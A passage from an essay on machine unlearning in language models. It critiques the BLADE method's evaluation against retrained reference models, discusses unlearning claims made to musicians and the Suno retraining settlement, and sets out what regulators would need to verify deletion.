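Suppose a reviewer receives a paper called "Unlearning Patient Records", whose method trains a model to refuse questions about those records. A reviewer who reserves "unlearning" for deletion would ask the authors to change the title or add a comparison with retrained models. One who accepts qualifiers would want "suppression" in the title and abstract. One who counts non-disclosure as unlearning would keep the title and check how hard the refusals are to bypass. If the abstract stated exactly what the method guarantees, all three would need the same evidence, so asking for that statement matters more than agreeing on the word. The case for reserving the word is stronger outside research, since a patient who reads that a model has "unlearned" a letter will probably assume that nothing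 of it remains.

### Reviewing a recent claim

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) presents an unlearning method that makes a language model uncertain about the forget set. At every position in a forgotten text, the method spreads the model's probability over more possible tokens until the model's uncertainty reaches 70% of the maximum, then leaves that position alone. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this is the uncertainty of a random choice among about 3,800 tokens. Before each forgetting step, the method trains the model briefly on the retain set to repair any damage, and it gives this repair more weight whenever performance on the retain set falls below a limit.

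The paper has strengths. Its main experiments use five seeds for each method and cover three benchmarks (TOFU, MUSE and KnowUndo, which covers copyrighted and private text). It compares BLADE with seven other methods in the same software framework. With four times as much MUSE news to forget, or four forget requests in a row, BLADE's combined score stayed between 0.523 and 0.552, while that of PDU, the strongest competitor there, fell almost to zero. The paper also includes tests with paraphrased questions, jailbreak prompts and automatically optimized strings, and it discloses that BLADE is vulnerable to relearning.

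Most of this is evidence for output suppression. The table shows results for 400 TOFU questions with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The combined score is the harmonic mean of usefulness and two measures of forgetting, one based on probability and the other on ROUGE-L. The paper reports scores for a retrained model, but lower probability and ROUGE-L always improve the combined score, even when they fall below the retrained model's values. The last column, which is not in the paper, adds up each method's differences from the retrained model on the first three measures.

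| Model | Usefulness | Probability of forgotten answers | ROUGE-L | Combined score | Distance from retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.379 | 0.677 | 0 |
| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.803 | 0.45 |
| PDU | 0.592 | 0.004 | 0.065 | 0.797 | 0.43 |
| RMU | 0.572 | 0.106 | 0.322 | 0.691 | 0.09 |
| GradDiff | 0.435 | 0.047 | 0.339 | 0.617 | 0.27 |
| NPO | 0.393 | 0.213 | 0.210 | 0.590 | 0.46 |

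BLADE has the best combined score of the eight methods but only the fourth-smallest distance from the retrained model. With 40 questions, it again ranks first on the combined score but sixth on distance. The paper describes the retrained model as an upper bound, but BLADE scores well above it. The distance is a crude measure, and RMU's small distance doesn't show that RMU removed the data's influence. But the ranking clearly depends on whether the target is zero or the retrained model.

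The same problem affects the private texts in KnowUndo. In the reported results, BLADE reduced recall of the forgotten content by 81%, while retraining reduced it by only 43%, from 0.665 to 0.378.

On MUSE, BLADE scored well below the retrained model on one dataset and well above it on the other. On questions about the forget set, it scored 0.089 for the Harry Potter books, compared with 0.303 for the retrained model, and 0.545 for the news articles, compared with 0.324. Lee, Huang and colleagues measured 0.639 for the original news model, so about 70% of the gap between the original and retrained models remained. Averaging the two datasets would have hidden both errors because they nearly cancel.

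The weakest part of the BLADE paper is its interpretation of the privacy test. BLADE's privacy-leakage scores on the three TOFU forget sets were 88.4, 50.5 and 56.5, and positive scores normally mean that a method pushed the model past the retrained reference. The paper acknowledges this but argues that the scores reflect "clean forgetting rather than model degradation", because the model still performs well on the retain set.

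Good performance on the retain set shows that BLADE didn't damage the whole model, but BLADE may still have made the forgotten texts look less familiar than they would to a model that had never seen them. The score combines several membership tests. If it came from a single test with an AUC of 0.5 for the retrained model, BLADE's 88.4 would correspond to an AUC of 0.94, and an attacker could find the withdrawn records by looking for the least familiar ones. PDU scored 4.9 on the set of 200 questions, which is much closer to the target, but the BLADE paper presents it as an advantage that only BLADE's scores are positive on all three sets.

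The unlearned model's answers also differ from a retrained model's. When asked who was arrested for certain murders in Harry Potter, it answered "197", and it answered some other questions with strings of meaningless tokens. A model retrained without the books would normally make a fluent guess. The authors argue that an obviously empty answer is safer than a plausible false one, and that a developer could easily replace it with "I don't know". That's a good argument for a product that must not disclose something, but it doesn't make the model any more like a retrained one.

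A reviewer would also ask about three details:

- BLADE leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, about 0.2% of the total for a 7-billion-parameter model. The authors mention as a benefit that switching these off restores the original model. A hospital using BLADE would have to merge the added parameters into the model it publishes and delete the original before it could claim that it no longer holds the old model.
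- In the relearning test, the authors trained the unlearned models on the forget set itself, with one seed, and BLADE's combined score fell by 69% on average. They report no such test on the retrained model. It would also have learned the answers from this training, so BLADE may be less vulnerable than the figure suggests.
- With optimized strings, no attack succeeded against BLADE on the smallest forget set, but the authors tried only 25 questions. The true success rate could be as high as 11%.

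The evidence supports the claim that BLADE strongly reduces disclosure on TOFU, the Harry Potter books and KnowUndo while keeping most of the model's usefulness. A claim that BLADE removes the data's influence would require several retrained reference models, measurements of the unlearned model's distance from them, the same relearning test on those references, and a test of derived capabilities. Training the references would be practical for TOFU, given how quickly Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a model of this size.

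### Benchmarks and promises to musicians

Benchmarks have adopted parts of the list unevenly. TOFU and MUSE supply a retrained model, but Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers use TOFU without that reference and count an answer as forgotten if the model doesn't reproduce it. RWKU, a benchmark for removing real-world knowledge, tests models with gap-filling questions, membership inference and adversarial prompts but has no retrained reference, so it measures how robust suppression is. The position paper appeared at ICML in 2026, but reviewers aren't obliged to apply its proposal.

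Companies make similar claims to people who don't read benchmarks. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) describes a pitch to musicians who hesitate to license their songs for training: "we can always take it back out later". Chris Castle, who writes about music policy and has launched an online collection of unlearning research, warns that a promise to leave songs out of future training doesn't prove that an existing model has forgotten them. Neither Houghton nor The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* names a company that made the pitch, so these articles don't show how common it is. Both come from people who campaign for musicians.

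The Trichordist makes a sound technical point when it compares removing a song from a trained model to removing the eggs from a baked cake. Retraining is like baking another cake without eggs, so a musician should ask whether the contract promises it and by when. The Trichordist's *The AI "License" That Isn't* warns that a licence may require retraining only twice a year, and that research suggests even retraining won't remove the songs. That second warning is too pessimistic if the company starts from scratch and finds every copy, but justified if "retraining" means further training of the old model.

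The evidence behind such promises is also thin for music. *No Encore* presents what it calls the first application of unlearning to a text-to-music model, and describes its results as preliminary. The industry also uses the word "unlearning" in other ways. Sony AI's *Protecting Creators Rights in the Age of AI* describes using unlearning to trace which songs shaped a generated one, which is data attribution and does not remove anyone's music from the model.

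Major record labels sued the music company Suno in 2024 over its training data. As part of a settlement with Warner Music, Suno agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one on licensed material, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026). Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno built the new version from scratch, using licensed Warner music and data from its users, and will retire the old models.

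This is replacement, so nobody has to measure a distance to a retrained model if the company can document what the new one was trained on. The user data deserve attention because, if they include songs that the old models generated, the new model could have picked up some of the old models' influence, much as language models can pick up traits from another model's outputs. Suno also blocks prompts that ask for a song in the likeness of a known artist, which is output suppression.

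### What a regulator needs

A peer reviewer judges whether a method works and normally assumes that the authors are honest, but a regulator judges the model of one company, which may benefit from misleading the regulator. The company could submit one model for testing and run another, or train its model to refuse exactly the questions it expects the regulator to ask.

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a developer arranges before or during training from audits of a finished model's outputs. The first kind can be strong under its own assumptions, but the developer has to plan for it before training. Output audits work on any model with a prediction interface, but they can become unreliable when the audited company adapts to them. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, also covers methods that inspect the parameters. But Thudi and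 colleagues showed that final parameters alone can't establish that a deletion took place, so a regulator also needs records of the training process.

A regulator would therefore require several things that a reviewer can usually do without:

- proof that the tested model is the one in use, for example a cryptographic fingerprint of its parameters that inspectors can check again without notice;
- access to the training data or a verifiable record of them, including the search for copies;
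- an account of every other model that contains the influence, such as old versions, backups, and models trained on the original model's outputs;
- test questions that the company has not seen; and
- a result for each person who asked for deletion, as well as the average.

Reviewers and regulators also need different statistics. A reviewer checks whether a method comes close to retraining on average over many runs. A regulator has a single unlearned model and must check whether its scores fall within the range of scores from retrained models. One score within that range is weak evidence, so the regulator needs many different tests, and should choose ones on which the original model falls clearly outside the range.

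Periodic retraining may be too slow to meet legal deadlines. Bogen and colleagues note that California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90, and that some laws make exceptions where deletion would take disproportionate effort. A company that retrains twice a year would keep a withdrawn record in its model for three months on average and six at most, even if retraining took no time. It could start filtering the record from its outputs on the day of the request. Where the law allows, a regulator could accept this suppression temporarily and set a date for removing the record from the model.

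The regulator also has to decide what the law requires, which no experiment can settle. For suppression, Bogen and colleagues expect a test of reasonable or proportionate effort, based on how hard it is to extract the information afterwards. They leave policymakers to decide whether an approximate method can replace retraining. Regulators may also order a company to delete a whole model, which avoids the measurement problem but costs the company much more. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025), another position paper, finds considerable gaps in many cases between unlearning and the uses AI regulation could make of it. A company that wants to rely on unlearning should therefore ask its regulator which claims in the table above it has to prove, preferably before training, while it can still arrange to keep the necessary records.
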